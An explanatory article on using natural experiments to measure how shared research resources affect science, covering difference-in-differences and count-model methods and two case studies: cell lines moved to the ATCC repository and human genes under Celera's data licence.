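# Natural experiments on how shared research resources affect science

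## What it means to measure the effect of a shared research resource

A shared research resource is a material, dataset, instrument, model or software package that many research groups use without having to rebuild it. Examples include a repository of human cell lines, the sequence of the human genome and an archive of satellite images. In artificial intelligence, they include open-weight models and alignment testbeds. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters other people can download, run and modify. An alignment testbed is a shared environment, benchmark or set of specially trained models on which researchers test methods for making AI systems behave as intended.

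Economists mostly rely on natural experiments to measure how much research a shared resource causes. A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes access to the resource for some units and not for others, almost as an experimenter would. A unit is whatever the economist follows over time, such as a paper, a gene, a strain of mouse, or a patch of the Earth's surface.

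A funding agency with a fixed budget can pay a laboratory for a new finding, or it can pay for something that makes existing findings easier for others to build on. MIT News' *How research goes viral* describes the US National Institutes of Health's choice as between expanding repositories of biological material and funding additional research projects. To choose well, the agency needs to estimate how much follow-on research (later work that builds on a given finding, material, dataset or model) would not exist without the resource.

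Counts of users and citations are easy to get, but they do not measure the effect of a shared research resource. Suppose that papers describing a repository's materials collect twice as many citations as other papers in the same journals. The repository may have made those materials easier to obtain and trust, so that more people worked with them. Or its curators may have picked materials that were going to be popular anyway. *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010), a study of a cell-line repository, introduced the distinction that much of this literature uses between selection and marginal effects. The selection effect is the part of a resource's apparent success that comes from promising work having gone into it, and the marginal effect is the extra follow-on research that the resource causes. Furman and Stern point out that comparisons of university patents with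 company patents have the same flaw. University patents might attract more citations because universities do more fundamental research or because they are more open about it, and the raw comparison does not separate these explanations.

User counts also include people who, without the resource, would have got the same thing from a colleague, built their own version, or answered their question another way. The marginal effect is the use that took place minus the use that would have taken place anyway. The use that would have taken place anyway is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same unit without the change in access. Nobody can observe it, because a cell line that was in the repository in 1995 can't also have been outside it that year.

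A randomized experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could toss a coin for each of 200 newly described cell lines, send about half to an open repository, leave the rest in their discoverers' freezers, and count the follow-on papers for ten years. Because the assignment would be random, the two groups would have the same scientific promise on average, and any difference beyond chance would be the marginal effect. Furman and Stern describe random assignment of discoveries to institutions as the ideal, but say they cannot carry it out. Discoverers decide what they share, a funder would have to keep useful materials out of circulation on purpose, and the results would take a decade.

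Natural experiments substitute for random assignment. They begin with an access shock, a sudden change in the price, terms or availability of a resource that already exists. For example, a laboratory may close and its collection move to a public repository. An owner can loosen or tighten a licence, or a supplier can cut the price. A company can release a resource it had kept private, or withdraw one that people had been using. How well the change substitutes for random assignment depends on why it happened. A collection's move is a good substitute if it happened because the keeper retired, but a bad one if it happened because demand for the collection was soaring.

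### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among comparable unaffected units from the change among affected units. In an invented example, the materials described in some papers become easy to obtain on a certain date. These papers average 10 citations each in the year before that date and 16 in the third year after it. Comparison papers, whose materials stay just as hard to obtain, go from 8 to 10 over the same period.

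| Citations per paper per year | Before | After | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected papers | 10 | 16 | +6 | 1.60 |
| Comparison papers | 8 | 10 | +2 | 1.25 |
| Estimated effect | | | 4 | 1.28 |

As a formula, with Y for average citations:

effect = (Y affected, after − Y affected, before) − (Y comparison, after − Y comparison, before) = (16 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 4

Two simpler comparisons would each overstate the effect by 2 citations. Comparing the two groups only in the later year gives 16 against 10, a difference of 6, but a gap of 2 existed before anything changed, which is the selection effect. Comparing the affected papers before and after also gives 6, but that includes the 2 citations that the comparison papers gained without the resource. Subtracting twice removes both errors. *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners by Baker, Callaway and colleagues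 (2025), lists among the method's attractions that it needs only four averages.

The method estimates the average effect on the units that the shock reached. Materials that stayed in private freezers might have gained either more or less from the same treatment.

The same four numbers also give a ratio. Citations to the affected papers grew by a factor of 16/10 = 1.60 and citations to the comparison papers by 10/8 = 1.25, and 1.60/1.25 = 1.28, or 28 percent more than expected. Subtraction and division make different assumptions about what would have happened without the shock. Subtraction assumes that the affected papers would have gained 2 citations, like the comparison papers, and reached 12, so the effect is 4 citations. Division assumes that their citations would have grown by 25 percent, like those of the comparison papers, and reached 12.5, so the effect is 3.5 citations.

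Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when an analyst can ignore this choice. The conditions are demanding: essentially, the shock must be as good as random, or the distribution of outcomes without the shock must stay the same over time, or the population must be a mix of units that each meet one of these conditions. In the invented example, if both groups had started at 8 citations, as random assignment would tend to produce, adding 2 and multiplying by 1.25 would both give 10. If the comparison papers' citations had not changed, both calculations would leave the affected papers at 10. The analyst has to choose because the groups started at different levels and the comparison papers' citations changed.

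For citations, the ratio is usually the more believable choice. Whatever raises citations everywhere, such as more journals or longer reference lists, probably adds more to a paper with 100 citations a year than to one with 2. Chen and Roth (2022) make the same point in *Logs with zeros?* about any two groups with different starting averages, for which equal percentage changes may be easier to defend than equal absolute changes.

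### Parallel trends and event studies

Everything above depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed alike without the shock. The groups can differ by any amount in quality and fame, as long as the difference in their outcomes would have stayed constant (or, for the ratio, their outcomes would have stayed in proportion).

Whether parallel trends are plausible depends on how units came to be affected. If a curator always accepts materials from famous laboratories, this introduces little bias, because lasting fame raises citations both before and after and so cancels out. If a curator accepts a material because its citations have just jumped, the estimate can be badly biased, in a direction that is hard to predict. If the jump was the start of a long climb, the climb is wrongly counted as an effect of the repository. If it was a fluke, citations fall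 back afterwards and the estimate is too low. Baker and colleagues make the general point that selection on permanent differences is compatible with parallel trends, whereas selection on recent fluctuations requires stronger assumptions about how outcomes change over time.

Timing can also distort the "before" figure. If researchers hear that a collection will soon be open to all and postpone their experiments until then, citations dip before the shock and the later rise looks bigger than it is. In such cases, Baker and colleagues advise dating the treatment from the announcement. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the shock. This condition fails when there is displacement, meaning that researchers merely switch from one material to another.

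The usual check is an event study, which makes a separate estimate for each year, relative to the last year before the shock, rather than a single before-and-after comparison. The table continues the invented example and shows the gap between affected and comparison papers in each year.

| Year | Gap in citations | Event-study estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third before | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Second before | 2 | 0 |
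| Last before | 2 | 0 (by construction) |
| First after | 3 | 1 |
| Second after | 5 | 3 |
| Third after | 6 | 4 |

The estimates for the earlier years are close to zero, so the groups were following similar trends before access changed. The later estimates show an effect that grows over time, as expected when people need time to obtain a material, run experiments and publish. Suppose instead that the gap in the three earlier years had been 0, 1 and 2. The affected papers would already have been gaining one citation a year on the comparison papers, and that trend alone would have widened the gap from 2 to 5 by the third year after the shock. Only 1 of the 4 citations could then be attributed to the resource.

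The parallel trends assumption is that the groups would have followed parallel trends after the shock if access had not changed. Similar trends before the shock do not prove this, and Baker and colleagues call those earlier years the "wrong" periods in which to test it. A rival resource might appear, or a field might become fashionable, in the same year that access changes. Estimating long-run effects requires a stronger assumption than estimating short-run ones, since the groups would have to stay parallel in every year up to the one being studied.

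The other difficulty is that yearly estimates from small samples can be so imprecise that "not significantly different from zero" means very little. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a teaching example on the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. None of their estimates for the years before the expansion differed significantly from zero, yet the average of these estimates was larger in size than all but one of the supposed effects afterwards. They warn against judging charts of such estimates by eye.

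They point instead to a method by Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, which tests whether the conclusion still holds if the trends were not quite parallel. In the invented example, the gap never shifted by more than half a citation from one year to the next before the shock. If it drifted for other reasons by up to that much in each of the three years afterwards, in either direction, the effect in the third year would be between 2.5 and 5.5 citations, a wide range that still excludes zero, before any allowance for sampling error.

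### Fixed effects, counts and incidence-rate ratios

Real studies follow hundreds of papers over many years, and four averages no longer suffice. The standard tool is a regression with fixed effects. A fixed effect is a separate baseline for each unit or year, and it removes differences that do not vary within that unit or year. Studies of citations typically use one set for articles, another for age and another for calendar years:

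expected citations of paper i in year t = exp(article baseline + age baseline + year baseline + ψ × Open)

"Open" equals 1 in the years after the material behind paper i became accessible and 0 otherwise, so ψ measures the effect of access.

The article baseline absorbs the permanent strengths and weaknesses of a paper, its journal and its authors, and with them the lasting part of the selection effect. The age baseline accounts for the way citations normally rise for a few years after publication and then decline. Without it, a shock that happened to reach young papers would look beneficial. The year baseline removes whatever affects all papers at once, such as growth in the number of journals. Because a paper's publication year and age determine the calendar year (a paper from 1990 is always five years old in 1995), the analyst has to leave out one extra age or year baseline. Furman and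 Stern deal with this in a footnote, and it does not change the estimate of ψ.

Baker and colleagues show that with two groups, two periods and complete data, a linear regression with unit and year fixed effects gives the same estimate as subtracting the four averages directly. This equivalence has misled people. When access changes at different dates for different units, the same regression can use papers whose materials opened early as the comparison group for papers whose materials opened late. If the effect on the early papers is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from the estimate. Baker and colleagues warn that the estimate can even have the wrong sign. They recommend estimating each clean two-group comparison separately and then averaging the results. Fixed effects also cannot remove something that changes within a paper over time, such as a sudden fashion for its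 topic, so the estimate still depends on the assumption of parallel trends.

The formula uses an exponential because citations are counts, which never fall below zero. Many papers get none in a given year, and a few get hundreds. Researchers used to handle this by taking logarithms, adding 1 first because the logarithm of zero does not exist. Chen and Roth show that the result is not a percentage, though people often read it as one. If a paper goes from 0 to 3 citations, its gain is log(4/1) = 1.39 when the analyst adds 1, but log(3.1/0.1) = 3.43 when the analyst adds 0.1. For a paper that goes from 30 to 33 citations, the choice hardly matters (0.092 against 0.095). The constant therefore determines how much weight a move away from zero gets, and the data provide no basis for choosing it.

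Count models avoid the problem by modelling the expected count, which is positive even where individual counts are zero. The basic count model, Poisson regression, gives ψ = 0.247 for the invented example, and exp(0.247) = 1.28, the ratio from the table. The Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so most papers with an expected 10 citations would receive between about 4 and 16. Actual citations spread far more widely, which is called over-dispersion, and ignoring it makes confidence intervals too narrow. One solution is to keep the Poisson estimate and correct its standard errors. Another is the negative binomial model, which adds a parameter for the extra spread. UCLA's *negative binomial regression* explains in its annotated example that the model reduces to the Poisson when this parameter is zero.

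Both models yield an incidence-rate ratio, the factor by which a count is multiplied. It is called a ratio because the coefficient ψ is the difference between the logarithms of two expected counts, which equals the logarithm of their quotient, and a rate because the counts are per year. A ratio of 1 means no effect, 1.28 means an increase of 28 percent, 2 means an increase of 100 percent, and 0.80 means a decrease of 20 percent. The effect is statistically significant only if the confidence interval excludes 1, not 0.

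The ratio is a multiple, so it doesn't show how many citations are added. At 1.28, a paper that would have had 2 citations a year gains about half a citation, and one that would have had 50 gains 14. A funder who wants to know the cost per extra paper also needs the baseline counts. The ratio also gives the percentage change in the average, which Chen and Roth distinguish from the average of percentage changes. For example, ten papers might have drawn 100 citations between them without access, 91 to one famous paper and 1 to each of the others. If access raises the famous paper's count to 119 and leaves the other nine unchanged, the total is 128 and the ratio is 1.28, the same as if every paper had gained 28 percent. Separate estimates for famous and obscure papers would distinguish the two cases.

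## Cell lines moved into a public repository

In the early 1980s, two American research institutes gave up their collections of cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for experiments. The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a repository that sells to any qualified laboratory, took in both collections, and a third in 1994. Furman and Stern tracked citations to the papers that had described these cells, before and after the cells moved to ATCC, and published the study in the *American Economic Review* in August 2011. The detailed figures below come from a June 2010 draft. MIT News' account of the published article agrees with the draft on the number of papers, the range of the main estimates, and the difference between leading and lesser-known journals.

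### What a biological resource center does

ATCC is a biological resource center, an organisation that collects, checks, stores and distributes research materials such as cell lines, microbes and DNA. National Academies Press' *The American Type Culture Collection* describes it as a private nonprofit that scientists founded in 1925 to hold cultures of microorganisms for the whole country. By 2009 it held more than a million materials and was sending out more than 250,000 a year. The materials in the study cost an average of $223 each.

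Without such a center, biologists mostly get materials from one another. A scientist writes to the laboratory that developed a cell line, and someone there mails a sample. Furman and Stern explain that this depends on the goodwill of people who may have reasons to refuse. The discoverer may not want to help a rival, or someone whose experiment could undermine the original result, and may ask for co-authorship in return for a sample. Few laboratories own good equipment for checking what they send. Companies also sell cells, but they choose cells that are cheap to store and make money quickly.

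Checking cell lines matters because they are easy to mix up. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa cells had contaminated dozens of the cell lines in wide use in the 1970s. HeLa cells descend from one person, Henrietta Lacks, who died of cervical cancer in 1951, and they grow vigorously enough to take over other cultures. Some scientists who believed they were comparing different cancers had been studying the same woman's cells, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Verifying cells benefits everyone, but a laboratory that does it alone pays the whole cost and gets little of the benefit. In its certification role, a resource center tests each material when it arrives and again at intervals, and spreads the cost over all the users.

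A center also gives every qualified scientist access on the same standard terms, so nobody needs the discoverer's permission. It preserves materials that have no obvious use yet. In the late 1960s Thomas Brock found the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* in Yellowstone's hot springs, and ATCC kept a culture of it. More than fifteen years later Kary Mullis used its heat-tolerant enzyme in developing the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA. A large center can also afford equipment and expertise that a small one can't. A collection that moves to ATCC gets certification, open access, preservation and scale all at once, so the study measures their combined effect.

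### Three collections change hands

Scientists and curators ordinarily choose which cell lines to deposit, so Furman and Stern looked for whole collections that had moved for reasons unrelated to demand for the cells.

| Collection | Previous home | Why it moved | Move to ATCC began | Linked papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor Immunology Bank | Salk Institute | Funding pressure at the institute | 1981–82 | 72 |
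| Human Tumor Bank | Sloan-Kettering | Institution-wide funding constraints | 1981 | 30 |
| Gazdar Collection | National Cancer Institute | Its keeper, Adi Gazdar, left for the University of Texas Southwestern | 1994 | 6 |

It's unlikely that 72 particular papers suddenly became more scientifically promising just as the Salk Institute had a budget problem. It's harder to rule out that ATCC agreed to take the collections because tumour immunology as a whole was growing.

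Scientists could get these materials before the move. All three collections supplied outside researchers, no company sold the same cells, and no patent or licence restricted them, unlike engineered mice, which were subject to DuPont's terms. The study therefore estimates the effect of better custody, as materials moved from a specialist collection at a research institute to a large repository with a catalogue and a testing programme, rather than the effect of first access. A cell line that had never left its discoverer's laboratory might gain more from deposit, or it might gain less, since someone had already judged the materials in these collections worth keeping and sharing.

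Furman and Stern's estimate may also understate how much good the transfer did. It in effect compares ATCC with the old collections running as before, but the institutes were short of money and Gazdar was leaving, so some of the cells might have been neglected without the transfer.

### The papers and the transfer window

ATCC's catalogue lists a research article for each material, usually the one that first characterised or used it. Furman and Stern used these listings to identify 108 linked papers. For each, they chose a comparison paper from the same journal and year, using a National Library of Medicine algorithm that ranks articles by the terms they share in titles, abstracts and subject headings. If no article was similar enough, they used the one printed just before the linked paper. They counted citations to all 216 papers in every year from publication to 2001, which produced 4,857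 article-years (one paper observed for one year).

*Replication data for: Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) describes the matching differently, with comparison papers chosen as the closest in citations before the transfer. That can't be true of the 2010 draft, where the linked papers already had far more citations by then. The published estimates span the same range as the draft's, so a loose description seems more likely than a new set of comparison papers. The difference still matters to anyone reusing the data, because matching on earlier citations would shrink the selection effect by construction.

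The date of a transfer is also imprecise. Some scientists heard about it in advance, and ATCC's checks were so thorough that some materials took 24 months to become officially available. Furman and Stern therefore used a separate regression term for the three years centered on the year of official deposit. The main estimate compares the years before this window with the years after it.

### Selection and marginal effects

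The linked papers received 11.1 citations a year on average and the comparison papers 3.5. Much of that gap existed before ATCC acquired the cells. In a model with one baseline for each pair of papers, the linked papers drew 112 percent more citations than their partners without the deposit (the selection effect), and their citations rose by a further 71 percent after it (the marginal effect). If a comparison paper gets 4 citations a year, its linked partner would get about 8.5 without the deposit and 14.5 with it. The model's estimate of the deposit's effect is therefore a factor of 1.7, whereas directly comparing 14.5 with 4 would give 3.6.

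Furman and Stern warn that the 112 percent figure applies only to this sample. They chose the linked papers for how their materials moved into the repository and the comparison papers for their similarity to the linked ones, so neither group represents biology in general.

Their preferred model gave each paper its own baseline, and the marginal effect rose to 125 percent. They then varied the model in several ways.

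| Model | Estimated marginal effect |
|---|---|
| One baseline per pair of papers | 71% |
| One baseline per paper | 125% |
| One baseline per paper, with a separate age trend for linked papers | 68% |
| Linked papers alone, calendar time in five-year groups | 63% |
| Linked papers alone, calendar time as a smooth curve | 58% |

The models in the last two rows use no comparison papers. They rely instead on the papers having been of different ages when their materials moved. If cells from a 1972 paper and a 1979 paper both reached ATCC in 1982, the first paper was about ten years old and the second about three. Between those ages, the later paper's citations reflect a period when its cells were at ATCC, and the earlier paper's citations reflect a period when its cells were not. This approach avoids the difficulty of finding a convincing match for a scientific discovery, but it adjusts less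 precisely for calendar time. Nearly all the deposits happened within a few years of each other, so a separate baseline for every year would have left too little variation to estimate the effect. A sudden rise in interest in tumour research around 1983 could therefore look like an effect of the repository in these two models.

Furman and Stern summarise their results as a boost of between 57 and 135 percent, though the draft's tables contain no whole-sample estimate as high as 135. Their earlier estimates fall within this range, at 81 percent in the first draft, of July 2002, and 91 percent in *A Penny for your Quotes*, a 2007 talk to the National Cancer Institute's forum on biospecimens (Furman and Stern, 2007). The estimate varied considerably as the sample and the model changed, but it never came near zero.

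The statistical uncertainty is also large. The draft's standard errors fit its stated significance levels only if they apply to the ratios, although the layout implies that they apply to the logarithms. If they do apply to the ratios, a rough 95 percent interval runs from 64 to 208 percent for the preferred model and from about zero to 180 percent for the model with a separate age trend.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because Furman and Stern treated each paper, or each pair, as independent evidence. There were only three transfers, two of them at almost the same time, and one collection supplied two thirds of the linked papers. Any other change in tumour immunology in 1982 would have affected all 72 of those papers at once. The results do hold when any one of the three collections is dropped, and in the 2002 draft each transferred collection showed an average gain of between 50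 and 100 percent, except one that had moved only a few years earlier. Still, with only three transfers, coincidence is harder to rule out than it would be with 108 independent papers.

### The years before and after deposit

Furman and Stern also ran an event study. The citation boost started at about 40 percent after the transfer window and exceeded 125 percent by the tenth year. They measured both figures against the window itself, an awkward baseline because citations had already started to rise during it. Citations to most papers decline a few years after publication. If the estimates are right, citations to the papers whose cells were at ATCC declined much more slowly, which is what preservation should achieve.

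Citations showed no clear upward trend in the nine years before the window. They rose a little in the second and third years before it, but this increase is noisy and depends on how the model handles the baselines for individual papers. A statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that all the earlier years were alike.

That test is weaker than it looks, because most of the papers were young when their material was transferred. The average linked paper appeared in 1979, and its material reached ATCC about four years later. Excluding the first year of the transfer window leaves roughly three years in which to measure the typical paper's earlier trend. The estimates for eight or nine years before the window come from the few oldest papers.

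A second problem is that the linked papers were typically still young when their cells were deposited. Citations to papers in the sample peaked around the third or fourth year after publication, and the deposit for a typical linked paper came close to that peak. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast citations would have declined without the deposit, which is inferred from the comparison papers. But the linked papers were more important from the start, and citations to important papers may well decline more slowly regardless of who keeps the cells. If so, the percentage gap between the two groups would have widened anyway, and the preferred model would count the widening as an effect of ATCC.

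The model with a separate age trend addresses this by allowing citations to linked papers to drift away from those to comparison papers at a constant rate, apart from any jump at deposit. The estimated drift is 2.8 percent a year, which isn't statistically significant but compounds to about 50 percent over fifteen years. With this trend included, the estimated effect of deposit falls from 125 to 68 percent. Furman and Stern also tested whether the effect grew with the years since deposit, but they could not separate that growth from the age trend. After deposit, a paper's age and the years since deposit increase together, so only the short period before the transfer could distinguish the two trends.

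The 68 percent estimate is more plausible than the 125 percent one if these papers would have kept being cited without ATCC, but the data can't show whether they would have. The estimates from linked papers alone, which take the age pattern from those papers, are 63 and 58 percent, and Furman and Stern used the 68 percent figure in their own cost calculation. About 60 to 70 percent is therefore the safer reading of the study, though the long-run effect may be larger.

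### Testing for substitution

Part of the rise in citations could come from scientists switching from similar cell lines that were harder to order. Scientists who had been citing one paper about a cell line might also have started citing the paper that ATCC lists in its catalogue instead, without changing their research.

Furman and Stern reasoned that the closest substitutes for a deposited material would often be other materials from the same laboratory, and the closest substitutes for a linked paper would be other papers by the same authors. From the 40 articles most similar to each linked paper, they picked the highest-ranked one that shared its last author, its first author or, failing those, several of its middle authors. Citations to these related papers rose by 75 percent after the deposit, whereas they should have fallen if researchers were merely switching from them to the linked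 papers. Furman and Stern also read 30 of the related papers and found that more than two thirds reported connected research by the same team, while about four to six used the deposited material, typically together with other materials.

The result rules out a simple shift of citations from a laboratory's other papers to the linked ones. Furman and Stern interpret the rise in the related papers as a sign that deposit helps a team's wider research agenda. This is plausible, because someone who obtains the cells will read the team's other papers too. Alternatively, interest in these teams' topics may have grown in the early 1980s. That would have raised citations to both the linked and the related papers, and the comparison papers, matched on shared terms, might have captured only part of the increase. If growing interest caused the whole rise in the related papers, the deposit would account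 for a gain of only 29 percent in the linked papers (2.25/1.75 = 1.29). If the deposit caused the whole rise, the 125 percent estimate leaves out a real benefit to the related papers. The true effect could lie anywhere between these two cases.

The test also can't detect people who abandoned a competing laboratory's cells, let alone displacement across a whole field. It would also miss a change in citing habits. A scientist who gets cells from a colleague may thank the colleague in the acknowledgements, but one who orders from a catalogue sees a reference printed beside the item and may cite it. The cited paper would then gain citations without any additional experiments, and no other paper would lose any. Furman and Stern argue that biology papers are short and cite mainly what they use, which limits the problem but doesn't remove this version of it.

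### Which papers gained, and who cited them

If certification is part of the explanation, deposit should help most where readers had the least reason to trust the original result. The evidence weakly supports this. Citations rose by 116 percent for linked papers from less prestigious journals and by 71 percent for those from top journals, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.10). The prestige of the authors' university had no detectable effect on the size of the increase.

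Furman and Stern also sorted the linked papers by how often they had been cited before the transfer, adjusting for calendar year and the time left until the transfer. The gains were 81, 143, 101 and 49 percent, from the least cited quarter to the most cited. The top quarter's low figure could partly reflect luck, since papers that had an unusually good run before the transfer would tend to fall back. But luck alone would give the least cited quarter the largest gain, and the second-least-cited quarter gained most. These results are a reason for repositories not to limit themselves to the cell lines behind famous papers, although a 49 percent gain for a heavily cited paper can still add more citations than a 143 percent gain for a less cited one.

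The sharpest contrast was between citing papers that the citation database assigned to a single subject, such as biochemical research methods, and those it assigned to several, such as microscopy and parasitology. Furman and Stern used the multi-subject papers as a proxy for broader and more complex projects, in which a misidentified cell line would waste more work. After deposit, citations from multi-subject papers rose by 154 percent, while citations from single-subject papers fell by 27 percent, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

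The rise fits the certification explanation well, but the fall doesn't, because better-kept cells should not discourage simple experiments. Some laboratories may have moved from simple projects to complex ones, in which case part of the gain was a change in the kind of research rather than additional research. Or the number of subject labels may reflect how far a material has spread beyond its original field more than it reflects complexity.

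Other results suggest a wider group of users. The yearly number of institutions that cited a linked paper for the first time rose by 98 percent, the number of new journals by 74 percent and the number of new countries by 91 percent. Open access would produce this pattern, since a laboratory without connections to the discoverer can order from ATCC. But any large increase in citations would bring in some new citers, and Furman and Stern call the findings "by no means dispositive".

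### Cost per citation

Furman and Stern used the results to compare the cost of a citation from a new research project with that of an extra citation from a deposit. For new projects, they took estimates from the economists James Adams and Zvi Griliches, who had related American biology departments' research spending to their papers and citations. The estimates ranged from $2,400 to $4,200 per citation, and they chose the lowest, which they adjusted to $2,887 in 2002 prices. They assumed that a deposit costs $10,000, the top of the range in a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both choices favour ordinary grants in the comparison. Furman and Stern then applied the 68 percent boost to the citations that various kinds of paper receive in five years.

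| Paper whose material enters the repository | Extra citations in five years | Cost per extra citation | Citations per dollar, relative to a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a biology department outside the top ten | 9.7 | $1,033 | 2.8 |
| From a top-ten biology department | 16.7 | $600 | 4.8 |
| Average paper in the study | 30.1 | $332 | 8.7 |
| Linked paper in the study | 41.0 | $244 | 11.8 |

Furman and Stern had presented a similar range, 3 to 10, in the 2007 talk. The ratios on those slides don't quite match the figures printed next to them (2,400 divided by 271 is 8.9, not 10.6), but the ratios in the 2010 draft do match their figures. MIT News reported the published result as a tenfold reduction in cost per citation and called it a rough calculation.

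If a funder expands a repository, the next material deposited will probably come from a fairly ordinary paper, for which a deposit produces about three times as many citations per dollar as a grant. The factor of ten applies to papers that were already drawing about 60 citations in five years. The smaller advantage is also sensitive to the size of the effect. To match a grant, a $10,000 deposit has to generate about 3.5 extra citations, which is a 24 percent boost for a paper with 14.3 citations in five years. The 68 percent estimate is well above this threshold, but the pessimistic figure of 29 percent from the related papers is only slightly above it. The linked papers themselves would need a boost of only 6 percent.

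The comparison also leaves out the cost of the follow-on research, because the $10,000 covers only the deposit and somebody had to fund each paper that supplied an extra citation. Papers that cite grant-funded work also need funding, so the omission doesn't obviously favour either side. A repository makes existing discoveries easier to build on, but it can't replace grants on a large scale because other laboratories still need money for the follow-on research.

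## Human genes under Celera's data licence and under patents

The cell-line study followed 108 papers, but these involved only three transfers. The sequencing of the human genome produced many more access shocks. In 2001 a private company, Celera, had the only sequence of 1,682 human genes and attached conditions to its use. These conditions stopped mattering over the next two years, as a public consortium called the Human Genome Project sequenced the same genes and released the data for free. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used these releases to estimate how much research the conditions had prevented. The details below follow the January 2013 revision of that working paper. Both the revision and the article published a month later in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Williams 2013) report that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development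 by about 20 to 30 percent.

### The race for the genome

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a molecule that carries information in the order of four chemical units called bases. Sequencing a gene means working out that order. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish by 2005. US policy at first gave the project's laboratories six months to release their data. In February 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put their data online within 24 hours of sequencing, a commitment known as the Bermuda rules.

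Under the Bermuda agreement, as given in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, all human sequence from large publicly funded centres should be free and in the public domain, but only "some centres" would automatically release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases each day. The Scientist's *Revisiting Bermuda* describes a later version, in which funders asked their large centres to release assembled stretches of more than 2,000 bases within 24 hours and raw fragments within a week. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily release to biologists who studied a nematode worm and shared data early to catch errors and coordinate their work. In the human project, the rules also addressed a worry that gene patents would hold back science. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own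 data policies to stay in the consortium.

Celera, led by Craig Venter, set out in May 1998 to sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project then brought its completion date forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft before that. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until April 2003. Between those dates, anyone who wanted a gene that only Celera had sequenced had to accept Celera's terms or wait for the public project to sequence it.

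### What Celera allowed

Celera relied on contract law. Users had to agree to its conditions before they could see the data, so Celera could restrict how they used it without patenting a gene.

| Use | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the genome online or on a DVD | No commercial use and no redistribution | Free |
| Non-commercial academic research and publication | The same | Free |
| Subscription to the database | Private agreement with Celera | Reportedly $5–15 million a year for drug companies, and $7,500–15,000 per laboratory for universities and nonprofits |
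| Commercial use | Licence from Celera | Negotiated case by case |

It was public knowledge in 2001 that all these genes would be free by 2003, but drug companies subscribed to Celera's database because they did not want to wait. Celera was also applying for patents on genes in the database. Most of the applications failed, but researchers in 2001 could not have known they would.

When the public project sequenced a gene, it ended Celera's control over the gene and also put the sequence into the public databases where biologists normally looked. The study therefore measures the combined effect of restrictive terms and absence from those databases. A biologist who had no objection to Celera's contract might still have overlooked a gene because they never searched the company's website.

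### Measuring research on each gene

Williams followed 27,882 genes, including 1,682 (6 percent) from Celera. She counted the papers on each gene cited in Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM), a catalogue of what scientists know about each gene. The average gene had 2.2 papers from 2001 to 2009, but more than half had none and one had 231. She also used OMIM for two measures of whether anyone had linked a gene to an observable trait, such as a disease. The stricter measure includes only well-established links, which 8 percent of genes had by 2009. The looser measure also includes uncertain links, and 45 percent of genes met it. To measure product development, she recorded whether GeneTests.org, a directory of laboratories, listed any diagnostic test that used the gene.

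The looser measure of gene–trait links counts any gene with an OMIM entry, including entries that simply describe a gene of known sequence. Genes without a link had no papers, and all but 19 genes with a link had at least one. This makes the measure close to a record of whether a gene had any papers, so the results for links and publications are not independent evidence. Curators may also have found it easier to write entries for genes in the public databases, which would make freed genes look better understood than they were.

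### Celera's genes compared with others from the same year

The simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and the 2,851 other genes whose sequences became available in 2001. Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each by 2009, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3 percent of Celera's genes were included in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. If Celera's genes had matched the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests.

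Some of that difference could be a selection effect. Both sides mostly used shotgun sequencing, which breaks DNA at random into small pieces, reads them and reassembles them, so chance played a large part in which side finished a given gene first. But the public project also ran a smaller effort targeting genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Those genes were likely to attract research whoever sequenced them, and the targeted effort made Celera less likely to sequence them first.

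To check for this, Williams looked at how many papers were published on each gene in each year from 1970 to 2000, before Celera's draft appeared. Genes that scientists already cared about would have more papers. She then tested whether these yearly counts could predict which genes came under Celera's licence. If they could not, the two groups of genes were probably similarly promising at the start.

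Genes with fewer earlier publications were more likely to be Celera's (p < 0.001). The relationship was weaker but still present among genes sequenced in 2001, by which time the targeted effort was probably a small part of the public work (p = 0.033). If earlier publications and Celera's holdings were unrelated, a pattern at least that strong would turn up about 3 times in 100. Because Celera's genes were already less popular, the raw comparison overstates the harm from its licence terms.

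She then adjusted for the earlier publications and, in a smaller sample, also for each gene's position in the genome. The table gives the estimated reductions as percentages of the average for all genes.

| Outcome by 2009 | No adjustment | Adjusted for earlier papers | Adjusted for earlier papers and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications since 2001 | 40% | 15% | 12% |
| Any gene–trait link | 36% | 35% | 28% |
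| Well-established link | 33% | 21% | 17% |
| Diagnostic test | 38% | 23% | 22% |

The adjustments reduce the publication estimate most. Celera's terms would then account for roughly 450 to 550 missing papers instead of 1,400, and a little over 20 missing tests instead of 40.

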